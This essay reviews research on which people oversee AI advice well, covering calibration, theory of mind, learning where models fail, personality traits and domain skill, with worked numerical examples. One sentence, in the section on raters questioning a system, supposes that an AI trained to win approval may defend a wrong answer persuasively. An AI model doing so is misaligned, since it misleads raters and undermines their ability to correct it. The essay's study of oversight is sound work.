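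In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), Yu, Moehring and colleagues had already analyzed 140 participants from the same experiment. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the experts' probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI reduced some radiologists' average error by as much as 1.4 points and increased others' by as much as 1.3. Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit.

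Radiologists' error without AI did not reliably predict how much they benefited from it either. An analysis can easily suggest otherwise if it uses the same cases to measure both skill and improvement. A radiologist who happens to misread a case without AI will probably do better on it the second time, with or without help, so weak radiologists will appear to benefit more even if the AI does nothing. In this dataset, Yu and colleagues found a strong and highly significant relationship when they used the same cases for both measurements, but it disappeared when they used separate cases. Martin also used separate cases.

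The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Martin also found no significant relationship between accuracy alone and benefit from AI, and in the subset of 140 radiologists, neither accuracy nor calibration was a significant predictor, even when the model included both. Together, the papers suggest that an employer can't use seniority or test scores alone to identify the radiologists who will gain most from AI. Considering calibration as well may help, but the evidence is weak.

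### Case-by-case confidence and the use of advice

*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) measured sensitivity as well as calibration. Its 89 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, rated their confidence, saw an artificial advisor's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They were then shown the correct answer. Each participant worked with seven advisors that differed in accuracy and in how informative their confidence was. The researchers calculated the best possible final answer on each trial, given everything the participant could have known, and used it to score how well participants weighted the advice.

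People with higher metacognitive sensitivity came closer to the ideal weighting, even after the researchers controlled for task accuracy. Overconfident people were further from it. The third closest to the ideal improved by an average of 13 points after advice, while the furthest third gained two points or less from most advisors. As in the calibration studies, these are associations between traits people already had.

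### Judging oneself while using AI

Using an AI system can make self-assessment harder, because people have to judge work that is only partly theirs. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT-4o on each. They got 13.0 right on average, compared with 9.5 in an earlier sample without AI, but thought they had got 16.5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they were right (82 out of 100) than when they were wrong (77). People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more.

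Much of this error seems to come from overestimating the AI. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7 out of 20, but participants thought it would have got nearly 18. They placed themselves about one question below it, which is close to the true difference. If overestimating the AI is behind much of the error, the error should change as models improve. With a model that gets 19 of the 20 questions right, people who mostly copied its answers and still guessed that they had scored 16.5 would be underestimating themselves.

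Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes the published version of the research, which had two experiments and about 500 participants. People who used ChatGPT overestimated their scores even though the researchers offered extra pay for accurate self-assessment. Most of these users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, so they had little chance to notice that an answer was weak.

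Other studies have mixed results. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed people in three waves, found that as people used AI more, the gap between how well they thought they did on complex problems and how well they actually did widened. But in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants on average underestimated their scores on a six-question final test, by 0.9 questions in the group without AI and 0.5 in the group with AI only. Neither this error nor metacognitive sensitivity differed significantly between the study's five groups. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* found that metacognitive sensitivity was barely above zero whether people had guidance from an AI or from other people.

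### Can people learn to judge themselves better?

Training can improve calibration. Caplin and colleagues cite several studies in which it did, including one where the training took less than an hour. Sensitivity appears harder to change. In a study they cite, Nadia Haddara and Dobromir Rahnev found that feedback on a perceptual task reduced bias but left sensitivity unchanged. The feedback in *Designing Against Deskilling*, which was meant to make people monitor their own thinking, did not significantly change either.

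Information about the AI may help people judge their own accuracy. *Knowing (not) to know* reports two experiments in which experts made predictions and could delegate any of them to an AI. Those who had seen explanations of how the AI reached its predictions matched their confidence to their performance more closely, which led them to delegate more often. Their sensitivity also improved somewhat.

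But better self-knowledge doesn't always improve the use of advice. In their second experiment, Zonca and colleagues told participants their own accuracy and confidence, as well as each advisor's. Participants were overconfident by 16 points on average, compared with 23 in the first experiment, where they had to infer this information from feedback. Yet they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on average, compared with 36% before, and their weighting was no closer to the ideal. Even when an advisor was 20 points more accurate than they were, participants' final accuracy was about four points below the advisor's. An employer who tells overseers their scores may therefore also have to tell them what to do when they disagree with the AI.

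### When the AI is nearly always better

All of these studies measure how much people gain from advice, and none has an advisor that is right 98% or 99% of the time. The age-guessing AI was wrong on about a quarter of the photographs, and the radiologists were already about 90% accurate without help. The results don't show whether calibrated people catch the rare errors of a far better system. The studies' evidence on AI errors is discouraging. In the few cases where the AI's probability was off by more than 80 points, Yu and colleagues found that seeing that probability increased the radiologists' error by 17 points on average.

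An overseer may conclude that the AI is nearly always better than they are. The first benefit of knowing this is that they stop overruling it on ordinary questions. They should then override it only when they have unusually good evidence, so the results depend heavily on whether they can recognize those cases. Suppose an AI system answers 10,000 yes/no questions and gets 200 wrong. On 200 of the questions, the overseer knows a decisive fact that the system lacks, such as something a patient said in person, and the system gets 60 of these wrong. An overseer who overrides it only on those questions leaves 140 errors. Another overseer feels equally certain about 1,800 further questions but is right on only 80% of them. If they override the system on those too, they leave about 470 errors, more than twice as many as if they had never overridden it.

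An average calibration score could easily miss this difference. Someone's average confidence can match their accuracy over a whole test even if they are wrong one time in five when they feel certain, provided they are underconfident on other questions. With a very accurate AI, the useful measure is how often a person is right when they claim to be sure.

Raters who know how accurate they are can also say when they can't judge an answer. Suppose a rater compares 100 pairs of answers, can assess 40 of them with 95% accuracy, and guesses on the other 60. If the rater records a verdict on every pair, about 68 verdicts will be right, and developers won't know which. If the rater marks the guesses, developers can keep the 40 verdicts that are 95% accurate and send the rest to someone else. Discarding the rest would leave the system without feedback on the hardest questions.

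Overseers who check the AI's work need to know a different fact about themselves, namely how often they would notice an error. Let $e$ be the AI's error rate, and let $H$ and $F$ be the rates at which the overseer objects to wrong and right answers, as before. If the overseer checks an answer and finds nothing wrong, the chance that it is wrong anyway is

$$\frac{e(1-H)}{e(1-H)+(1-e)(1-F)}$$

Suppose the AI is wrong 2% of the time and the overseer never objects to a right answer. An overseer who catches 90% of errors reduces the risk of accepting a wrong answer to 0.2%. One who catches 10% reduces it only to 1.8%, but if they believe they catch 90%, they will underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of nine. In the calibration studies described here, people estimated how likely their own answers were to be right, not how many of someone else's errors they would catch.

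Overseers who don't know how often they catch errors can still decide in advance which answers to check. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that people who feel confident or reassured while using AI are more likely to leave verification to the AI. One remedy it mentions is knowing that a decision with real consequences needs at least one independent check, however convincing the answer feels. An overseer can apply this rule without being able to tell which answers are wrong, as long as someone or something else can check them.

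## Inferring what the AI knows and where it fails

An overseer who knows their own accuracy still needs some idea of what the AI knows. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells someone that a tenant can end a lease early because it assumed the law of another country. One user might accept the answer, while another might guess what went wrong, name the country and ask again. Psychologists call the ability to reason about what another agent knows and intends theory of mind. It is the most reliable individual trait for predicting who works well in human teams. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) investigated whether it also predicts who works well with a language model. The question makes sense even if the model has no mind, because a user can still infer what information it has or lacks.

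### Ability alone and ability with AI

Riedl and Weidmann reanalyzed ChatBench, a public dataset of 11,008 answers from 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions in math, physics and moral reasoning. Participants first answered questions alone, usually three, and then nine more while chatting with an AI. Each person was randomly assigned either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones.

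People working alone got 55.5% of the questions right. GPT-4o alone got 71% and Llama alone got 39%. After allowing for question difficulty and differences between people, GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. Added to 55.5%, these gains put the pairs at roughly 80% and 72%, so even people working with Llama, the weaker model, did much better than people or Llama alone. The 2025 version of the paper reported larger gains, of 29 and 23 points.

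To compare individuals, Riedl and Weidmann gave each person one score for solving problems alone, $\theta_i$, and another for solving them with AI, $\kappa_i$. Each question $j$ also has a difficulty $\beta_j$, which changes by $\gamma_j$ when people have AI. The chance of a right answer is

$$\text{alone: } \mathrm{logit}^{-1}(\theta_i-\beta_j), \qquad \text{with AI: } \mathrm{logit}^{-1}(\kappa_i-\beta_j-\gamma_j)$$

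The function $\mathrm{logit}^{-1}$ converts the gap between ability and difficulty into the probability of a correct answer. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Because the model accounts for difficulty, drawing hard questions doesn't lower a person's score. Three solo answers give little information about one person, so the model pulls uncertain scores toward the average. For the same reason, Riedl and Weidmann draw conclusions only about the whole group.

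A model that scored each person's solo and collaborative ability separately predicted unseen answers better than a model with one score per person. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, and among people who had answered six questions alone it was 0.64, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.79. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one ability that the other predicts, so even at 0.79, solo ability would predict only 62% of the variation in collaborative ability. Riedl and Weidmann therefore conclude that at least 38% of that variation is not predictable from solo ability.

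Some of the 38% may be ordinary variation from one set of questions to the next rather than a distinct skill. Two sets of solo questions, which should measure the same ability, correlated at 0.82 rather than 1 after correction for noise. Collaborative ability also covers everything that affects results with AI, including how people phrase requests and whether they accept the replies.

The AI narrowed the differences between people, partly because the best solo performers had less room to improve. An advantage in solo ability helped less than half as much with AI as without it. The part of collaborative ability unrelated to solo skill helped more on questions that the AI tended to get right, so it seems to be partly an ability to get good work out of a capable system, which is different from catching its errors.

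### Gains beyond copying

Participants could have improved just by copying the AI. Riedl and Weidmann found that people also improved on questions the AI could not solve alone, but they included any question that the AI got right in no more than half of separate test runs. If an AI answers a four-option question correctly 45% of the time, someone guessing at random, who would be right 25% of the time, would still do better by copying it.

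A stricter test used only questions that the person and the AI each had less than a 50% chance of getting right alone. The pairs scored 4.6 points higher than they would have by always following the more accurate partner (95% interval 0.9 to 8.1). Copying can't easily explain this gain, though it is much smaller than the overall gain.

Some ChatBench participants answered before they could chat with the AI. In 1,395 cases, either the participant's first answer or the AI's answer was right, but not both. For these cases, Riedl and Weidmann measured how often participants kept their own answer when it was right and how often they switched to the AI's when it was right, then added the two rates. Someone who switched without regard to which answer was right would score 1 on average, and participants scored 1.47. People in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analyzed scored only about 1.14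 on the same measure. Being able to ask questions may have helped the ChatBench participants tell which answer was right, although the tasks and AI systems also differed.

### Scoring theory of mind from prompts

The ChatBench participants had not taken a theory-of-mind test, so Riedl and Weidmann estimated their theory of mind from their messages. For each question, GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, read the person's messages without the AI's replies. It rated them from 0 to 5 for signs that the person was reasoning about what the AI knew or needed to know. Ratings were high when people supplied missing context, explained how much they already understood or challenged an answer. Greetings and thanks also counted. Ratings were low when people typed keywords as if into a search engine or told the AI to answer a question without including it.

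Riedl and Weidmann checked GPT-4.1's ratings against human ratings of 120 conversations. The human raters hardly agreed with one another (0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement), and GPT-4.1's ratings agreed moderately with the average human rating (0.42).

People with higher theory-of-mind scores did better with AI, and the score predicted accuracy with AI more strongly than accuracy when working alone. The two effects differed by 0.65 on the log-odds scale for each point of the score (95% interval 0.02 to 1.26). That interval barely excludes zero, and it includes zero under some other statistical assumptions Riedl and Weidmann tried. The estimate for solo work was 0.40, too imprecise to show whether theory of mind matters there. A narrower score that ignored signs of rapport gave a clearer difference of 1.53 (0.48 to 2.57). The original score had a correlation of only 0.22 with the part of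 collaborative ability unrelated to solo skill, so it would be a poor way to select individual overseers.

The score also predicted the quality of the AI's replies, while solo ability did not. People whose messages on other questions scored highly got better replies, and people got better replies than usual on questions where they scored above their own average. Experience with chatbots does not easily explain the second finding, because a person's experience would be the same on every question.

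None of this shows that theory of mind caused the better results. A detailed request can produce a better reply whatever its writer was thinking. The score covers every message in a conversation, including those written in response to the AI, so a good reply could raise the score. GPT-4.1 rated both the messages and the replies, and its preferences might have affected both ratings. Some of the signs it looked for, such as asking the AI to confirm an answer, are just ways of checking. Riedl and Weidmann controlled for the length, spelling and readability of messages, which strengthened the link between the score and reply quality, but they acknowledge that their data can't establish a cause. A better test would train a random half of participants to consider what the AI is missing and compare their results with the others'.

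### Advice that people cannot question

Overseers often can't question the system. A rater may see only two finished answers, and a manager may see only a report. Riedl and Weidmann also analyzed a dataset that is closer to this situation and that Gagan Bansal and colleagues released in 2021. It contains 65,840 answers from 1,621 people, who either judged whether book or beer reviews were positive or answered logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Of these, 283 people worked alone. The other 1,338 saw an AI's answer, confidence and explanation before they responded, but could not reply to the AI.

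| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| People alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| People with AI | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Effect of advice where the AI was right | +6.3 points | +11.3 points | +24.7 points |
| Effect of advice where the AI was wrong | −10.9 points | −13.2 points | −14.2 points |

People with AI beat both people alone and the AI alone on all three tasks. But all of their gains over people alone came from questions the AI got right. On all 23 questions it got wrong across the three tasks, people who saw its advice did worse than people without it. They would have done much better if they had taken the AI's answer whenever it was right and otherwise matched people working alone. They achieved only 21% to 38% of that possible improvement over whichever scored higher, people alone or the AI alone. Their advantage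 over the AI in logical reasoning may also be specific to the 20 questions used, because the estimate for similar questions ranges from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 9.9.

The figures for book reviews imply that people overrode about 70% of the AI's wrong advice and 5% of its right advice. If they kept overriding at the same rates, they would help less as the AI improved, and once it was more than about 94% accurate, their decisions would be less accurate than its advice.

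Participants differed in how good their judgment was and in how readily they deferred to the AI. On beer reviews and logical reasoning, deference varied nearly as much as judgment. Someone who scores well with one AI may therefore not score well with another that is wrong more or less often.

Riedl and Weidmann plausibly attribute the contrast between the two datasets to conversation, but the datasets also differ in other ways. In the 2021 study, which used fixed classifiers, participants always saw the wrong answer on the questions counted as AI errors. In ChatBench, an AI that usually failed a question could still have given the right answer in a particular chat. To isolate the effect of conversation, researchers would have to give participants the same model's answers and let only a random half of the participants ask about them.

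For now, skill at working with a chatbot is weak evidence that someone will make a good rater. Much of that skill may lie in supplying context and asking follow-up questions, which a rater who only reads a finished answer can't do. Developers could let raters question the system before rating its answer. But a system that has learned to win approval may defend a wrong answer persuasively, so developers would need to test this procedure on known errors.

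### Learning where an AI fails

An overseer who can't question a system may still learn which kinds of cases it gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*. They use "error boundary" for the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong, and "mental model" for a person's idea of where that line is.

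Participants decided whether objects on a simulated assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting right advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Participants could also press a button that gave the right answer but earned nothing. They had no way to judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning when to trust Marvin. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One participant first distrusted small red circles, then small blue ones, and after about 45 rounds worked out that color was irrelevant.

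People did better when they needed one rule to describe Marvin's errors than when they needed two. They also learned, though more slowly, when Marvin was wrong about most objects of one kind and none of the others. They hardly improved when Marvin was wrong about 85% of one kind and 15% of the rest. The payoffs may explain part of this failure, because accepting advice on the more reliable kind earned an average of only 1 cent per object. Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of participants to remove careless workers, which probably made people look better at learning than they are.

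Language models are harder to learn about because their errors seldom follow such a simple rule. People may instead assume that what is hard for a person is also hard for an AI. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested this with math problems on which ChatGPT's accuracy was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on the problems people found harder.

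In another experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and saw the result each time. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people were right on 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name and a humanlike style, 55% of participants settled on this policy, compared with 73% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Thinking of an AI as an agent may help people communicate with it, but assuming it has a person's strengths and weaknesses can lead them to trust it on the wrong problems.

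People don't always react more strongly to errors that seem strange, such as failures on easy tasks. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool making one, three or five errors in ten attempts to draw diagrams. The errors fell on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn $0.50 if it succeeded. Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five, and errors on simple diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on complex ones. At the success rates participants saw, a chance to use the tool would have been worth $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five. Bids fell much less than this value did, although success also depended on the instructions that participants wrote.

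### Teaching people about an AI's errors

Teaching people where a model fails has had mixed results. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) revisited an earlier attempt that had not made people more accurate when they answered questions with GPT-3.5. The researchers asked 20 people whether they would use the model on each of 20 questions, taught them descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 people became better at predicting its failures. But the questions were the same both times, and the study had no untaught group for comparison.

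The lessons also misled people on some subjects. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% for questions about moral scenarios, apparently because participants applied descriptions that didn't fit. Correctly predicting a failure improves the final answer only if the person can answer the question or refer it to someone who can.

Better models may have fewer error patterns that overseers can learn. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school math problem on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. They found five for GPT-3.5, which covered 38% of its errors, and one for GPT-4o, which covered 11%. An overseer who learned GPT-4o's pattern perfectly would still have no warning of the other 89% of its errors. A lower cutoff would reveal more patterns, but overseers would then have to doubt many more right answers.

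Knowing how a system works is also different from knowing when it fails. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and Liao (2026) had 48 people write cover letters with an assistant that sometimes offered ungrammatical suggestions. Those who had read how the assistant worked understood it better and found it more usable than those who had read what it did, but they also left more grammatical errors in their letters.

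Practice on real outputs may work better. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026), participants could accept a machine translation or request a professional one. With practice, they became better at predicting where the machine was wrong, especially if they knew some of the source language. They relied mainly on visible signs of error, which would help less if a system's wrong translations read as smoothly as its right ones.

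An overseer's knowledge of a model can also become outdated when its developer releases a new version. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that updates should be compatible with what users have learned to expect. Bansal and colleagues describe related experiments in which updating an AI to a more accurate version sometimes made people's results worse, because the update introduced errors where they had learned to trust the AI. Suppose an old model makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, all of a kind that its overseer knows to check for. If the new model makes only 20 errors but 15 are of another kind, an overseer who still checks only for the old kind will miss 15 errors, up from none.

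## Personality and thinking style

A questionnaire can measure personality in minutes, and personality changes much more slowly than knowledge of an AI system, which can go out of date with the system's next version. If certain traits made people better overseers, an employer could screen applicants for them before showing them any AI answers. However, most studies measure who takes more advice rather than who can tell good advice from bad.

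### Age, gender and nationality

A meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues put the average weight of advice at 0.39 and found no effect of judges' age, gender or cultural individualism. They urged caution about these null results, partly because they had little data on the young and the old. In the only included study with people aged 65 or over, those participants gave advice about rental prices a weight of 0.58, compared with 0.43 among students. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), by contrast, the chance that a person changed their decision after seeing AI advice fell with age, by 0.36 percentage points per year, or about 11 points over 30 years.

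Bailey and colleagues' test for gender was weak because it compared samples with more women to samples with fewer. Kausel, Ventura and Bonaccio (2019), in *Paying due heed to others' opinions*, pooled 48 comparisons of men with women and found that men took less advice by 0.22 standard deviations. If the average weight each person gives advice has a standard deviation of about 0.13, which is typical of such experiments, the gap is roughly 3 percentage points. Results in Bailey and colleagues' data vary between studies with a standard deviation of about 12 points, which could easily hide a gap that small. The gender difference seems to come mainly from a larger share of men ignoring advice completely, and overconfidence explains part of it.

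A later experiment did find a difference between cultures. Schultze and Chen, in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, asked 149 German and 142 Chinese students to estimate the annual rainfall of unnamed regions from three or six imperfect measurements per region. The students then saw a simulated advisor's estimate and knew whether it was based on three or six measurements. The ideal weight for the advisor's estimate is easy to calculate because it equals the advisor's share of all the measurements. It is 50% when both have the same number and 67% when the advisor has six and the student three.

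Chinese students took more advice than German students but adjusted less to its quality. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.44, compared with 0.37 for the Germans and an ideal average of 0.50. The Chinese students most often averaged their own estimate with the advisor's, while the Germans most often ignored the advice. When the advisor had six measurements instead of three, the ideal weight rose by 0.17, and the Germans raised theirs by 0.09 and the Chinese by 0.05. The Germans also took slightly less advice when they had more measurements themselves, but the Chinese students showed no sign of doing so. Schultze and Chen did not preregister the study, and nationality may not fully explain the differences because the German students were about five years older on average.

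### Narcissism

Narcissistic people tend to overrate themselves and underrate others, which should make them poor at taking advice. Stöcker and Schütz (2024), in *Don't tell me what to do! Narcissism and advice taking*, pooled 11 studies with 2,697 participants and found a correlation of −0.12 between narcissism and advice taking (95% confidence interval −0.17 to −0.06). The correlation was about the same whether or not the researchers had described the advisor as an expert. It averaged −0.15 in the nine published studies and −0.04 in the two unpublished ones. This difference was not statistically significant, but two unpublished studies are too few to rule out publication bias.

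Even this small link depends on how researchers measure narcissism. In three studies, Kausel, Culbertson and colleagues (*Too arrogant for their own good?*, 2015) found it only when they measured how narcissistic people were at that moment, or when they measured the lasting trait and controlled for extraversion. An employer who gave applicants only an ordinary narcissism questionnaire might therefore find no link. The researchers also found that a low opinion of other people's competence explained why narcissistic people dismiss advice, while greater confidence in their own answers did not. In a fourth study, the link was strongest when participants expected to justify how they had reached their decisions. Requiring overseers to explain their decisions could therefore make narcissistic ones less receptive to advice.

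Newer research divides narcissism into three parts: antagonism toward others, grandiosity, and vulnerability, which involves insecurity and shame. In two studies, Schultze-Gerlach (*The Complex Link of Narcissism and Advice Taking*) found that people high in vulnerable narcissism took more advice and that grandiosity had no consistent effect. Antagonistic people took less advice, but only when advisors could see how much of it they had used. They may ignore advice partly to snub the advisor. If so, antagonism might matter less with an AI advisor, because people have less reason to care whether it notices the snub. This is a guess, because the abstract that reports these results doesn't mention AI advisors.

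### Agency and power

Psychologists use "agency" for a group of traits that includes assertiveness, independence and belief in one's own competence. *Some People Heed Advice Less than Others* (Schultze, Gerlach and Rittich, 2017) measured agency in three studies with 793 students, who estimated distances between European capitals and, in two of the studies, people's weights from photographs. The advice came from an earlier participant of average accuracy, so the ideal was to count the advice and one's own estimate about equally.

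The correlation between agency and the weight of advice was −0.16 in the first study, −0.17 in the second, and −0.02 in the third, which was the largest and the only one preregistered. The pooled correlation is −0.11, with an interval that barely excludes zero (−0.22 to −0.01). If the true correlation is that small, even the third study, with 351 people, had only about a 50% chance of detecting it.

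People high in agency took less advice because they considered themselves better at the task. They were slightly better, with a pooled correlation of −0.09 between agency and the error of their first estimates, so Schultze and colleagues regard their behavior as fairly sensible. But greater accuracy justifies giving advice only slightly less weight, and participants on average gave it a weight of 21% to 24%, less than half of what it deserved. A difference of one standard deviation in agency changed that weight by only one or two percentage points. An employer who avoided assertive applicants would lose a little accuracy and barely reduce the general neglect of advice.

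The first study also shows how easily a convincing personality finding can turn out to be wrong. When Schultze and colleagues excluded the 86 students who had taken part in similar experiments, the correlation for agency strengthened to −0.29, and a correlation of 0.22 appeared for communion, which covers warmth and concern for others. The second result was plausible, since warm people might think better of their advisors. But when the researchers recruited only newcomers for the second study, the correlation with communion disappeared.

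Power affects people much as agency does, but power depends on position as well as character. Kausel and colleagues describe experiments by See, Morrison and others (2011) and by Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in which participants with more power were more confident and took less advice. In the 2012 experiments, people who felt powerful resisted advice from experts as well as novices. Schultze and colleagues note that these experiments deliberately held expertise constant, so the powerful participants had no good reason for their extra confidence. Outside the laboratory, people who reach powerful positions may also be more competent, so some of their resistance to advice may be justified.

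### Need for closure and the quality of advice

Research on the need for cognitive closure bears more directly on the ability to tell good advice from bad than the studies of narcissism and agency do. Need for closure is a preference for any firm answer over continued uncertainty. It varies between people, and fatigue, noise or time pressure can raise it temporarily.

Pica, Milyavsky and colleagues (2021), in *The epistemic bases of changes of opinion and choices*, ran two experiments with 352 people, one about a legal case and the other about consumer choices. People with a high need for closure (a strong desire for a definite answer) were influenced more by the advisor's authority and less by the quality of the advice. An overseer like this might accept a weak answer from an AI system with a strong reputation.

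Yang and Li (2022) reported a similar pattern in *The Effects of Need for Cognitive Closure and Advice Quality*, a study of 145 students who had never traded stocks. The students predicted the prices of 30 stocks with help from an advisor who was right either 80% or 60% of the time, and they learned the result after each prediction. Everyone had 15 seconds to answer, but half saw a countdown, which was meant to induce a need for closure. Students without the countdown took more advice from the better advisor, while those with it treated the two advisors alike.

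This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The pattern appeared only when Yang and Li took the logarithm of one plus the weight of advice. With the ordinary weight, neither the countdown nor the advisor's accuracy made a significant difference. Even on the logarithmic measure, the pattern explained only about 0.2% of the variation. The analysis also treated about 4,350 predictions as if each came from a different person, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Students rated the better advisor as more accurate whether or not they saw the countdown, so those under pressure may have noticed the difference without acting on it. The experiment tested time pressure rather than a lasting trait, so it may help an employer more with setting deadlines than with hiring.

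Other traits may change which features of an advisor people respond to. In *Determining the relative importance of antecedents to advice utilization during decision-making*, Bonaccio found this effect for openness to experience, agreeableness and a habit of depending on others for decisions. These traits were only somewhat important, and the advisor's expertise and intentions mattered most.

### Enjoying thought and catching an AI's errors

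Need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy hard thinking, seems useful in an overseer. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which people who scored higher on it followed less of an AI's wrong advice. That result alone does not show that they were better at telling right advice from wrong, since they may have followed less of the AI's advice overall.

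Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, separately recorded how people responded to right and wrong advice. In their first experiment, 359 people answered seven questions from a cognitive reflection test, each with a tempting answer that a little thought shows to be wrong. Of these people, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer on some questions and the tempting wrong one, with a confident explanation, on others.

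Participants consulted the AI on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they overrode 20% of its wrong answers and 7% of its right ones. This corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.6, much the same as in the age-guessing experiment. People working alone got 46% of the questions right. Those with access to the AI got 71% right when its answer was correct and 32% when it was wrong.

Shaw and Nave then compared these results with participants' scores on several questionnaires and a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. People with a higher need for cognition were more accurate on the questions where the AI was wrong, but they also consulted it less. When they did consult it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its wrong answers, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit. They may have solved more of the puzzles themselves,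 since people who enjoy thinking tend to do well on cognitive reflection questions.

People who avoided the AI lost little accuracy here because it was wrong about half the time. If right and wrong answers had the same effects, access to an AI that was right 90% of the time would raise accuracy by about 21 percentage points, and people who preferred to work alone would miss most of that gain. Need for cognition doesn't always predict who avoids AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found no significant link between the trait and whether people used AI on a task, while a favorable attitude to AI did predict use.

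Fluid intelligence and trust in AI had clearer links to error catching in Shaw and Nave's experiment. After consulting the AI, participants with higher fluid intelligence were less likely to follow its wrong answers, while those with greater trust in AI were more likely to. Fluid intelligence is an ability, however, and its advantage might disappear on questions that even able people cannot answer. People with a higher need for closure were more likely to adopt the AI's answers, but the trait didn't predict their accuracy.

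A reflective thinking style is only weakly associated with good decisions in general. *Thinking Styles and Decision Making* (Phillips, Fletcher and colleagues) pooled 89 samples with 17,704 people and found a correlation of 0.11 between reflection and performance on decision tasks. Actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to look for evidence against one's own view, may be more relevant to oversight. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) measured it with a 13-item scale, alongside need for cognition and cognitive reflection. Open-minded people might change their minds more readily when an AI disagrees with them, whether the AI is correcting a mistake or arguing well for a wrong answer.

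### How much a questionnaire improves selection

The table sorts the traits by what these studies found about how much advice people take and how well they tell good advice from bad.

| Trait | Amount of advice taken | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | Slightly less | Not measured |
| Agency | Slightly less, but not in the preregistered study | Not measured |
| Power | Less | Resisted experts as well as novices |
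| Need for closure | No consistent difference | Possibly worse |
| Need for cognition | Mixed results on using AI | More accurate when the AI was wrong, but not reliably better at rejecting its answers |
| Trust in AI | Consulted AI more | Followed more wrong answers |
| Fluid intelligence | No clear difference | Followed fewer wrong answers |

Narcissism has the best-established link to the weight of advice, but a correlation of 0.12 is of little use in hiring. Suppose an employer wants overseers who will take more advice, so it gives 200 applicants a narcissism questionnaire and hires the 100 with the lowest scores. If both narcissism and advice taking follow bell curves, about 54 of those hired will take more advice than the typical applicant. Hiring at random would give about 50, and a test with a correlation of 0.5 would give about 67.

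Screening applicants with a narcissism questionnaire would raise the average weight of advice among those hired by about a tenth of a standard deviation, or roughly one percentage point. The real gain may be smaller, because applicants can guess which answers will get them hired. In Bailey and colleagues' data, people moved 11 points further toward the advice when researchers described the advisor as high quality than when the description was neutral. An employer who wants overseers to take more advice from a reliable AI system would probably achieve more by telling them how reliable it is.

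## Domain skill and checking an answer one could not have produced

Domain skill can help someone check an AI system's answer that they could not have produced, by giving them knowledge the system lacks, a sense of what is implausible, and an idea of where to look. A nurse may have seen a patient react badly to a drug, even though the records the system read don't mention the reaction. A structural engineer may notice that a proposed beam is half the usual depth and doubt the design before calculating anything. A contract lawyer may know which clause usually decides a dispute and read that one first. A long career doesn't guarantee any of this, and years of experience did not predict which radiologists benefited from AI.

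Private knowledge adds less as AI systems improve. Suppose an overseer knows the answers to a fraction $k$ of the questions for certain and adopts the system's answers to the rest. If the system's accuracy $a$ is the same on both kinds of question, the overseer's final accuracy is

$$k + (1-k)\,a$$

which exceeds the system's accuracy by $k(1-a)$. The table shows the results for an overseer who knows 20% of the answers.

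| AI accuracy | Accuracy with this overseer | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 10 |
| 75% | 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 92% | 2 |
| 99% | 99.2% | 0.2 |

At every level this overseer corrects a fifth of the system's errors, but none on the 80% of questions they couldn't have answered without it. The real gain is probably smaller, because an AI system also tends to be right on questions whose answers people know for certain.

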